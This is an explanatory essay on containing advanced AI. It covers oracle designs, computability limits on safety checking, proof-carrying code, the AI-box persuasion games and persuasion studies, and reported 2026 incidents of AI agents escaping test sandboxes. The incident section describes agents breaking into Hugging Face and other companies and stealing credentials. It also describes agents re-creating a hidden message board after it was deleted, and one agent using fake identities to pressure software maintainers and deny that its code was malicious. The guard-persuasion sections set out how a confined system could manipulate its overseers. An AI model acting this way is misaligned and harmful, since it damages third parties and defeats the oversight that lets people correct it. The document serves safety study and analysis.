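If people can't reliably check an oracle's answers, they might instead remove its reason to give bad ones. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and that release brings the highest possible reward. Under these pessimistic assumptions, an ordinary oracle would give the answer that gets it released. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe two designs that they argue would still be safe.

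Their *counterfactual oracle* can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. After it answers a question, for example about a company's profit next quarter, chance decides between two outcomes:

- Usually, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and then read the answer.
- Occasionally, the answer stays hidden from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic scorer waits for the actual profit figure and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

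A manipulative answer works only if somebody reads it, and by then the oracle's reward is already fixed at zero. The oracle therefore does best by answering as if an erasure will happen. Its reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true figure and o is the oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², which gives the highest expected score for reporting the true expected value. The best answer is then the expected value of F given an erasure. Since nobody sees the answer in an erasure, F can't depend on it, and the oracle can't gain by making a self-fulfilling forecast.

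The tradeoff is that users get a forecast for a world where nobody saw it. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to predict 6, and publishing this raised the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The only prediction that would have come true once published was 10.5.

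People sometimes need to know what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. A forecast that a dam will collapse, for example, is valuable even if people respond by repairing the dam. But the design only suits questions that an automatic scorer can settle. To ask whether a medical treatment works, the operators must be ready to test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs, and the scorer must be safe from tampering. They also can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that if a hypothetical question flatly contradicts the system's training data, any probability may count as a valid answer.

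Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, chooses from a list of answers that its operators believe are safe. It would still prefer an answer that led to its release, but no such answer is on the list. Its reward depends only on the current question, so it gains nothing from a scheme that spans several questions. For instance, operators could ask which of ten shares will do best next week and give the oracle a reward of (10 − rank) ÷ 9, so that picking the top share earns 1 and picking the bottom one earns 0. People read these answers, so naming a share could push up its price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which announcing the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

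This oracle can choose among options but can't invent one, which rules out much of what people want from a superintelligence. Splitting a longer answer into short pieces reintroduces the danger. Suppose operators trust any five-bit message but need to choose among 1,024 answers, which takes ten bits. They could get five bits from each of two oracles, but the halves can be harmful together even if each is harmless alone. If the operators can't check the first half before they request the second, each oracle can supply part of a message that gets both oracles released. The fifty-page design document would come in 240,000 five-bit pieces, and operators would have to check each one.

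Both designs also assume that the oracle pursues the reward its designers chose, although training may give a system other goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to build a system with no stake in what happens. Their predictor estimates how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed collection of data. The data present most text as a record of what somebody claimed, so that the predictor treats a person's stated wish as a fact to explain and not a goal to copy. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. A separate layer of software uses the predictor to estimate the risk that releasing an answer would cause harm, and withholds the answer if that risk is too high.

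To cause serious harm, such a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that does this. Their argument does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and they state what the data labelling must achieve but do not give a finished method for it. Even if they succeed and the answers are honest, people will still act on them.

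### The argument from computability

Another way to keep a useful system safe would be to work out in advance whether running it will harm anyone. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no procedure can do this in every case. Their proof builds on a result about the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program will stop or run forever.

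1. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can solve the halting problem for every program. If one existed, you could write a program that applied the procedure to its own code and then did the opposite, running forever if the verdict was "stops" and stopping if it was "runs forever". The verdict would be wrong either way.
2. Suppose that a procedure called Harm could always tell whether running a given program would harm people.
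3. Take any program T, and write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program reaches the harmful step only if T stops.
4. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. Since T could be any program, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So Harm can't exist.

To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program a general-purpose computer can, and that at least one thing it can do is harmful. They define containment as stopping the system whenever it would do harm and letting it act otherwise. Containment in this sense requires the Harm procedure, so no program can guarantee it. They accept that approximate methods may work, but the error rate, however small, can never be zero.

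The proof is correct, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, explains why. The core of the proof, which goes back to the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, concerns a procedure that must work for every possible program. Showing that one particular program is safe doesn't require such a procedure. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

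Later work on an example used by Alfonseca and colleagues supports this point. A *busy beaver* is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping, and no procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. When they published in 2021, nobody had settled the case of five-state machines, a very simple kind of program. An online collaboration settled it in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

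The argument also applies to ordinary software. A web browser can run any program that a web page contains, so no procedure can decide, for every possible page, whether it is harmless. Browsers therefore limit what a page can do instead of predicting what it will do. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people already run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety, but they doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and questions whether a system that did run them would count as superintelligent. Alfonseca and colleagues had dismissed formal verification (mathematically proving that a program meets a specification) because it works only for restricted kinds of program, while the hardest human problems seem to need an unrestricted one. The theorem doesn't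 settle whether they do, which remains an open engineering question.

### What a checker can still do

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes these limits more exactly by considering a gatekeeper that decides whether an AI assistant's programs may run. If the rule is that a program must never do some forbidden thing, the gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program until it happens, but no amount of watching can confirm that it never will. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and do the forbidden thing only if it finds one. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and Pérez-Acle notes that nobody has proved it.

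A time limit makes the question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation for the whole period. But no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than that in every case. For a superintelligence that would work for years, a full test run would take about as long as the work itself.

Pérez-Acle also measured how often the problem arises, using 2.2 million random programs. Only 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest unsafe programs, a test of eight steps missed 30%, a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%, and a test of 128 steps missed none. But when programs were written to defeat a particular gatekeeper, seven of the eight gatekeepers judged every one incorrectly. Only the gatekeeper that ran each program for the full time limit judged them correctly. A superintelligence that knew how its gatekeeper worked could write such programs.

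Some of those errors are harmless, though. One of the seven gatekeepers rejected every program, so its only errors were rejections of safe ones. Under Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment, this is still a failure, because the gatekeeper must allow every harmless program. But an operator who fears a catastrophe can accept unnecessary rejections, and no theorem rules out a gatekeeper that rejects whatever it can't verify. Such a gatekeeper is less useful, since it will reject some valuable programs along with the dangerous ones.

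Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that even if people have verified the present version of a system that can rewrite itself, no general procedure can decide whether the next version will be safe. He thinks having another AI system do the checking doesn't help, because a supervisor capable of auditing a general intelligence would be one too, and would need its own supervisor. He is answering Melo and colleagues, who proposed building only systems guaranteed to stop. He grants that people can verify one such finite system at one moment, but argues that they can't verify every system it might become. This is a serious objection to certifying a self-improving system once and then leaving it alone. The objection has less force if the system must prove that each new version is safe before anyone runs it,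 although it would then have to give up any improvement it couldn't prove safe.

### Running only programs that come with a proof

The physicist Max Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose, in *Provably safe systems*, that powerful computers should run a program only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a safety specification. People would write the specification, with help from AI. An AI system would write the program and find the proof, and a short, trusted program would check the proof. This avoids the computability argument because nobody has to judge every possible program. The computer would reject any program without a valid proof, even a harmless one.

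The proposal relies on proofs being far easier to check than to find. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker with only 300 lines of code that can verify proofs in standard mathematics. People would need to understand the checker and the specification, but not the proof, and they wouldn't need to trust the system that produced it. No system can prove something false, however intelligent it is. This is the strongest reply to the problem of checking work that nobody could have invented, because it holds even if the system is hostile.

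Tegmark and Omohundro consider the insides of language models too messy to verify easily, so they expect AI to extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. They concede that a system might need roughly human-level general intelligence to do this to itself, which some researchers think would be too late. Tegmark and Omohundro see more promise in having a second AI system study the first. Proving ordinary code correct can still take enormous effort, as it did for a small operating system called seL4. The hardware must also behave as the proof assumes, so Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs about the chips and tamper sensors.

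A proof also covers only the properties written in its specification. Engineers can state precisely that nobody may access a computer without valid credentials, and Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with goals like this before attempting "Don't harm humans". Such proofs could make an oracle's confinement much more secure and let people safely use some of the software it writes. Its advice on medicine or economic policy is harder to prove safe, because somebody would first have to describe in formal terms how people will respond to it and what counts as harming them.

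## How a confined system could persuade the people who guard it

A mathematical proof might establish that a sealed computer never opens a network connection without valid credentials, but no proof covers what the person who holds the credentials will do after a month of talking to the system. Operators can't easily do without such a person, because they want someone to be able to widen the system's access once they trust it.

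The person in charge of the off switch could also be persuaded. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, expects that a system much cleverer than people could talk them out of switching it off. In a 2023 interview with CBS, he said such systems would be very good at convincing people because they would have learned from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli. If he is right, a system that can talk to the person in charge could avoid being shut down even without access to the switch.

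### What might move a guard

*Social manipulation* means getting people to act for the system's ends through persuasion, deception, bribery or threats. The AI Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page for safety researchers, gives several examples. The system might promise wealth and power to whoever frees it, or offer the cures that Chalmers mentioned. Such promises become more believable as the system proves useful. For example, a guard who has seen it design ten drugs that worked has good reason to believe it can design another.

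The system could also appeal to a guard's conscience. The guard may feel responsible for deaths the system could prevent if it were released. Or the guard may come to believe that the system has a mind, as the Google engineer Blake Lemoine did about the chatbot LaMDA in 2022, and decide that it deserves its freedom. If a less careful company is about to release its own system, the guard may also think that keeping this one confined is more dangerous than letting it out.

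All of these appeals could consist entirely of true statements, so teaching guards to spot lies would not protect them. Deception, by contrast, can work without the guard deciding to release anything. An engineer might approve a file believing it is a routine repair, or pass a system as safe because it behaved well during tests. To threaten a guard, the system needs something to hold over them, like the affair in Anthropic's blackmail experiment. Threats are also risky for the system, because a guard who refuses now knows that it is hostile.

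### The AI-box experiment

In 2002, Yudkowsky began testing people who said they could not imagine anything a machine could say that would make them release it. The game, which Chalmers cited, takes place in a private text chat between an AI player and a gatekeeper. Yudkowsky wrote down the rules after the first two games:

- The players talk for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper has to stay engaged.
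- The AI player may lie and manipulate but can't offer or threaten anything outside the game.
- The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and willingly lets the AI out, so a trick doesn't count.
- The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad arguments, flat refusal and dropping out of character.
- Neither player reveals what happened in the chat, apart from the result, unless both agree.

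Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, promising them $10 and $20 if they held out. Both let him out. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he described three later games against people who had offered stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two, and stopped playing because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. He has revealed almost nothing about his method, except that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way".

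Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games. Unlike Yudkowsky, whose opponents had come to him, Corwin approached his own and set no time limit. According to the AI Alignment Forum, many but not all of his opponents let him out.

Later players have had mixed results. Tuxedage lost a game in January 2013, then reported one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, and lost two more games that September. Tuxedage thought gatekeepers should win by default, and believed at the time that hardly anyone else had ever won as the AI. That overlooks Corwin's games, which suggests that the record is patchy.

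*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes how Datawitch went into a game certain of winning and gave in after about four hours. The opponent was a housemate who knew Datawitch well, and no money was at stake.

### What the games can and cannot show

If the reports are honest, the games show that typed messages can persuade a forewarned person to open the box. A single release is enough to show this. The games are much weaker evidence of how often it would happen. Even if Yudkowsky's five games had been a random sample, his three wins would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

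The players were not a random sample. Yudkowsky's first two opponents had said they could not imagine giving in, and the other three had offered to pay him if he won. Many later players came from an online community that prides itself on taking unusual arguments seriously. Players may also be more likely to report surprising results. One reader of Datawitch's account had won as the gatekeeper and wondered how many other gatekeeper wins had gone unreported.

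Secrecy makes it hard to rule out other explanations. A gatekeeper might have given in to draw attention to the dangers of AI, or secretly accepted a bribe. Someone who read the chat log of Tuxedage's winning game confirmed that the players had followed the rules, but nobody has published such a check on Yudkowsky's games.

Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because he expected readers to see what had worked on somebody else and insist that it would never have worked on them. This happened when *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) gave a detailed account of a game. One reader replied that anybody worried about an unfriendly AI would never do what the gatekeeper had done. The reader may have been right, but a different gatekeeper would have faced different arguments, so resisting one approach is little evidence that someone would resist another.

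The low stakes make the game easier for the AI player. A gatekeeper who gives in loses $10 or some pride, and knows that no dangerous machine will get loose. Yudkowsky's two losses came in games with thousands of dollars at stake. That might mean people resist harder when it matters, but three games are too few to tell. His opponents in those games also seemed to him more curious than convinced that they couldn't lose.

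Other features make the game harder for the AI player. The player is a human with only a few hours, while a real guard might face a superintelligence every working day. The player also can't win by giving the gatekeeper a harmful design or bribing them with real money.

The rules also remove several ordinary safeguards. The gatekeeper can't consult friends or a committee, and if the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed. So the game tests one isolated person who has to decide on the spot, and no sensible operator would choose to guard a system that way.

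*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* notes that prison guards seldom release prisoners voluntarily, even prisoners cleverer than they are, and doubts that Yudkowsky could talk his way out of a cell in an afternoon. It concludes that AI researchers make unusually weak guards, because they enjoy strange scenarios and pride themselves on changing their minds. A reader objected that most prisoners have little to offer and that a guard who frees one will probably be caught. Both points suggest that a guard's resistance depends on the job as well as the person. An operator can make an unauthorized release punishable, but can't limit what a superintelligence could promise the guard.

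### Persuasion in controlled experiments

Experiments with real AI systems avoid some of these problems. They have published methods and large samples, and no human has to play the part of the AI. Most of them measure something milder than a decision to release a confined AI, usually a change of opinion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems shifted opinion by about 13 points compared with a chat about something neutral, more than any group of human persuaders did.

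| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift in opinion (points) | Lead of the AI systems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. When the researchers estimated each human persuader's ability separately, none exceeded the AI average.

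The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The result gives no sign of a mysterious power over minds, but it is only mildly reassuring, because the slowed-down AI still did as well as some of the best debaters in the world.

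The last experiment measured behaviour instead of opinion. The AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. But giving to a respected charity is very different from breaking a rule at work, and donors had no reason to think the AI's request was harmful.

Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion toward both right and wrong answers. In an experiment with 1,242 people, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader tried to steer quiz takers to a particular answer. The human persuaders earned bonuses for success, and the quiz takers earned money for correct answers, so following bad advice cost them money. Quiz takers chose the suggested answer about 68% of the time with Claude and 60% with the humans. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quoted the team's call for "urgent ethical and regulatory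 discussions" about AI persuasion in his newsletter on AI research.

A confined system might also be more persuasive if it has personal information about its guards. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate an issue with either another person or GPT-4. When the researchers gave GPT-4 basic facts about a participant, such as age and politics, the odds that the participant would move toward its side were 81% higher than against a human opponent. Without those facts, GPT-4 had no significant advantage.

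A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that personal information made little difference. In it, 19 models argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Giving a model information about the participant made it only about 0.4 points more persuasive on average. Telling it to use facts and evidence added about 2.3 points over a simple instruction to be persuasive. The larger sample makes this study the better guide to short political conversations. Its findings may not apply to a guard a system has studied for months, because participants provided only their initial views and a few personal details.

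The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A guard who knows the subject might catch the errors, but few people can check a steady stream of claims during a conversation. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained only 36% to 42% of the original shift in their views.

Unlike a trained gatekeeper, these participants had no duty to resist and nothing to lose by changing their minds about a policy. A guard also knows that the system may be trying to manipulate them, and *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) weakly suggests that this awareness helps people resist. People generally preferred AI-written advertisements to human ones, but not when the advertisements told them to buy before stocks ran out. The researchers think readers recognized the sales pressure and became sceptical. However, a system that understood this would avoid obvious pressure, and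 a guard who works with it every day can't stay suspicious of every helpful answer.

### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Yudkowsky originally claimed that a mind faster and better than a human one could probably take over a person's mind through a text terminal. He argues that when people can't think of an argument that would persuade them, they have only failed to find one, and a better search might succeed. The opposing view is that there are firm limits on how far people can be persuaded, so a superintelligence might be only somewhat more persuasive than a good human speaker. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues raised the possibility of "hard psychological limits" on how far anyone can change another person's views.

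Their measurements lend some support to the second view. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive, so a hundredfold increase would add only about 3 points if the trend continued. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports that more capable models persuade better, and that weaker ones sometimes harden people's original opinions.

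Models can also become more persuasive without getting larger. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points in how much they shifted opinions, though only the training that followed their basic language training was different. In another test, the researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would shift a person's opinion most, and used it to choose every reply. This raised a small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of the much larger GPT-4o. A confined system could improve in a similar way by learning from its guards' reactions.

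The 2026 results show that an AI can be more persuasive than the best human persuaders, at least in text conversations where it can write as much as it likes. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. But nobody has found anything like control over a person's mind, and slightly more than half of the opponents who talked to an AI remained unpersuaded.

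A limit on how well a system can persuade people on average would not necessarily keep it confined. A political campaign has to persuade thousands of voters, while a confined system may need just one guard to give in once. Even if almost every attempt fails, more attempts make it more likely that one will succeed.

### How small chances add up

If a system has a 1% chance of persuading its guard in any one conversation, the chance that it fails 300 times in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. It therefore has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, perhaps within a year or so of daily work.

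If the system must instead persuade two people in the same round of conversations, and their decisions are independent, its chance of success is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand, per round and about 3% over 300 rounds. This large improvement in security depends on assumptions that may not hold, as the table shows.

| Arrangement | Chance of release within 300 rounds |
|---|---|
| One guard | 95% |
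| Two independent guards who must both agree in the same round | 3% |
| The same, but if one guard gives in, the other has a 20% chance of doing so | 45% |
| Two independent guards, each of whom stays persuaded after giving in once | 90% |
| One guard, but operators notice one in ten failed attempts and end the conversations for good | 9% |

If two guards work for the same company, read the same answers and fear the same competitor, an argument that persuades one will often persuade the other. The system might also persuade one guard and rely on that guard to persuade the other, who is more likely to trust a colleague than a machine.

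The 90% figure has a different cause. The guards are independent, but the system no longer has to persuade both at once. It can persuade one in March and the other in October. To get the full benefit of a second guard, operators would have to make each approval expire quickly.

The 1% figure is an illustration, and no one has measured the real rate, which would probably change over time. A system that learned from each failure would improve with practice, but a guard who had heard the same plea fifty times might find it easier to refuse.

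### Precautions for gatekeepers

The simplest precaution is to restrict what the system can say. If it can only choose answers from a fixed list, as the low-bandwidth oracle does, it can't give a guard a long argument. If users need free text, operators can limit its length and delay each reply. Hackenburg and colleagues found that such limits removed the AI's advantage over expert humans, although the AI remained persuasive. Questions should also be narrow, such as a request for the strength of an alloy, so that they don't invite the system to discuss its own future.

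Limiting contact with the guards gives the system less chance to persuade them. If it gets only 30 conversations instead of 300, the 95% chance in the example falls to about 26%. Shorter conversations also leave less time for pressure to build up. Yudkowsky advised AI players to ask for at least two hours, and Tuxedage called the time limit the AI player's enemy. Rotating the guards would keep the system from getting to know any of them well, but it would also expose more people, one of whom might be unusually easy to persuade.

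Operators could make guards more independent of each other by choosing them from different organizations and keeping the system from passing messages between them. Yudkowsky suggested testing committees of gatekeepers but said he didn't have time to do it himself. In one version, the AI could speak privately to each member, who might then report the conversation to the others. Such tests would be more informative about real confinement than more games with a lone gatekeeper.

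Delay may be just as valuable. The gatekeeper who released Tuxedage, a player called SoundLogic, no longer stood by the decision on reflection, and said the lapse had lasted quite a while. A rule requiring a week's wait and a second confirmation, away from the system, would give such a lapse time to pass. The rule would help less if the gatekeeper's values had sincerely changed, or in an emergency where people really would die because of the wait.

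The essay on *The Lord of the Rings* recommends choosing guards with simple moral convictions they aren't inclined to rethink, or people trained to resist persuasion, such as spies. Such guards might reliably refuse to release the system but lack the expertise to notice something dangerous hidden in a technical document. Operators could have experts without the power to release the system examine its answers, and give that power only to people who never talk to it. This would reduce the system's influence but not remove it, because the experts could still pass on a persuasive argument in their reports.

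Guards should also report every attempt at persuasion, and operators should treat a clear attempt as a reason to stop the system. In the example, catching one attempt in ten lowers the chance of release from 95% to 9%. But attempts are hard to recognize, because a true and relevant warning about a competitor can look exactly like manipulation. If guards report every warning, people may soon stop reading the reports.

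Today's nearest equivalent to a gatekeeper is often a company employee who reads a model's test results and decides whether it is safe to release. One reader of Datawitch's account pointed out that these employees may also overestimate their resistance to persuasion. They don't usually think of themselves as guarding a prisoner, and they have commercial reasons to approve a release. A company could require more than one employee to approve each release, but its executives could later change that rule, so a system able to influence the executives would have less need to persuade the employees.

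## What happened when AI systems got out of test environments in 2026

AI systems got out of their developers' test environments several times in 2026. They found weaknesses in the isolation or used internet connections that people had left open by mistake, and none is known to have persuaded a guard to let it out. Most were *agents*, AI models connected to tools so that they can carry out long tasks by themselves, and most were taking tests of hacking ability. Before releasing a model, developers run these tests to learn how much damage it could do. They usually switch off some of the safeguards that the released version would have, because they learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. The agent is told to break into something inside a sandbox, which is supposed to keep real targets out of its reach.

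### The email in the park

The first widely reported case involved Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described on 7 April as the company's most capable model to date. During testing, an earlier version got out of a secured sandbox and sent a researcher an unexpected email. Futurism reported that the model also posted about what it had done on several obscure public websites without being asked.

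The AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos Preview Reportedly Posted Sandbox Exploit Details to Public Websites* (2026) reports that the testers had instructed the model to get past the network restrictions and contact a researcher. The email showed that the model had done so. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* for TIME, leaves out this instruction and presents the email as the way Anthropic learned that the model had gained unauthorized access. The test is good evidence that the model could escape, but not that it would have tried to without being asked. The public posts are more troubling because they went beyond the assignment.

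### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment without being told to. The company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models found a previously unknown weakness in the environment's isolation and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident".

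Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the damage described in OpenAI's technical report. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a tool the company used to monitor its security. Booth considered the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and noted that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

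OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and using an improvised message board, where agents in separate sandboxes could leave each other notes. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the board, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face followed in the second week of July. Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

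Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. The company stated that its security team discovered the activity internally, but Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* cites sources who told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after somebody had notified the FBI. Both may be true, since the team could have found the traces in its own records after the FBI knew. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI noticed a week or more after the problematic behaviour began.

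The message board was also hard to remove. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that OpenAI rebuilt the system hosting it, cancelled the stolen credentials and deleted the board, but the agents then re-created it by another method and resumed working together.

### Tests with a connection nobody knew about

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the systems of a total of three real organizations. Each model's task was to find secret information hidden on another computer in a made-up scenario. Each model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the computers were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular,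 a company that runs such tests.

Other companies then reported similar accidents. In August, Meta said a mistake by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, which the model used to break into another company's systems. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) carried a report that the model had also altered those systems. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) covered further cases at OpenAI, including a break-in at a real website that happened to share its name with the test's fictional target.

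Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, during another test that Irregular ran. Google knew about the break-ins by July but disclosed them only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked (Willison, 2026). Google said it had considered disclosure unnecessary because Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time it determined that the company was real.

The models behaved quite differently when they met evidence that their targets were real:

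| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target appeared to be real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company's credentials and several hundred rows of its data | Recognized in its written reasoning that the company was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 computers that ran harmful software it had published, and then more of one security company's systems | Considered the possibility, concluded that it was in a simulation, and continued |
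| Anthropic's internal research model | One company's online application | Concluded that the company was real, and stopped |
| Google's Gemini | Protected systems at three companies | Stopped each time |

According to Mythos 5's reasoning, publishing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but the model then wrongly treated the computers' date, which was in 2026 and correct, as proof that somebody had staged the scene.

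Anthropic's earliest case dated from April, so these break-ins had gone unnoticed for up to three months. The two affected organizations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed them either. The failures were also rare, which makes them hard to catch in advance. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If every run independently carried that risk, a trial of 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of revealing the problem.

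### An attempt to deceive a human reviewer

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a real attempt by an AI system to manipulate somebody who stood in its way (*Incident Report*, 2026). This was not an escape, because the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access.

Seven models made 122 attempts at a set of hacking challenges. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test's scope, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project that it seems to have wrongly connected with its task. The project's maintainers had to approve the change, so the agent looked up who they were, created fake identities and used them to press for approval. When somebody publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second fake identity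 to vouch for the code. In its reasoning, it planned to wait a few minutes before posting so that the endorsement would look independent.

A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed it on 28 July and shut down every run within an hour. But AISI warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. The maintainer wasn't guarding the agent and couldn't have released it, so the incident is weak evidence of how well a trained gatekeeper would resist an AI system. It shows why requiring two approvals isn't enough if the system can supply the second one itself.

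AISI cautioned that it couldn't tell how far the agent had treated these people as real. The agent's instructions also didn't forbid manipulation, and a mistake in some versions of the task led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed within the rules. Agents behaved this way even in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

### More cases in the autumn

In September, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the agents had used a public site as another message board and that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks. Outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public library of software, in May. On 20 September, a model got out of another restricted environment at OpenAI. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the security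 upgrades made since July had been insufficient, and *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) reported that the kill switch had failed.

Some of the later discoveries were minor. In October, *The New York Times* reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website. The department processed none of them.

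### Weak sandboxes or strong models

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. Commenting on the July case in Booth's article, he asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if developers can't contain one of this ability.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubted that OpenAI had contained the model in the first place. She called sandboxes "notoriously insecure" and noted that this one was never sealed off, because it let the models connect to a service for downloading software. Khlaaf used to audit safety systems of the kind found in nuclear power plants, whose operators often physically disconnect critical computers from the internet. By that standard, OpenAI wasn't using strict confinement, so the July escape is little evidence of how well strict confinement works.

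Khlaaf is right about the sandbox, but that doesn't answer Hobbhahn's question. OpenAI had described the environment as "highly isolated", so its staff either overestimated the barrier or used the phrase loosely. The download service was there because the models needed software for their work, which is the usual reason operators leave a gap in a barrier. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that related incidents had been happening inside the company for some time. The employee said staff always try to fix the weaknesses, but nobody can fix everything a creative AI might exploit.

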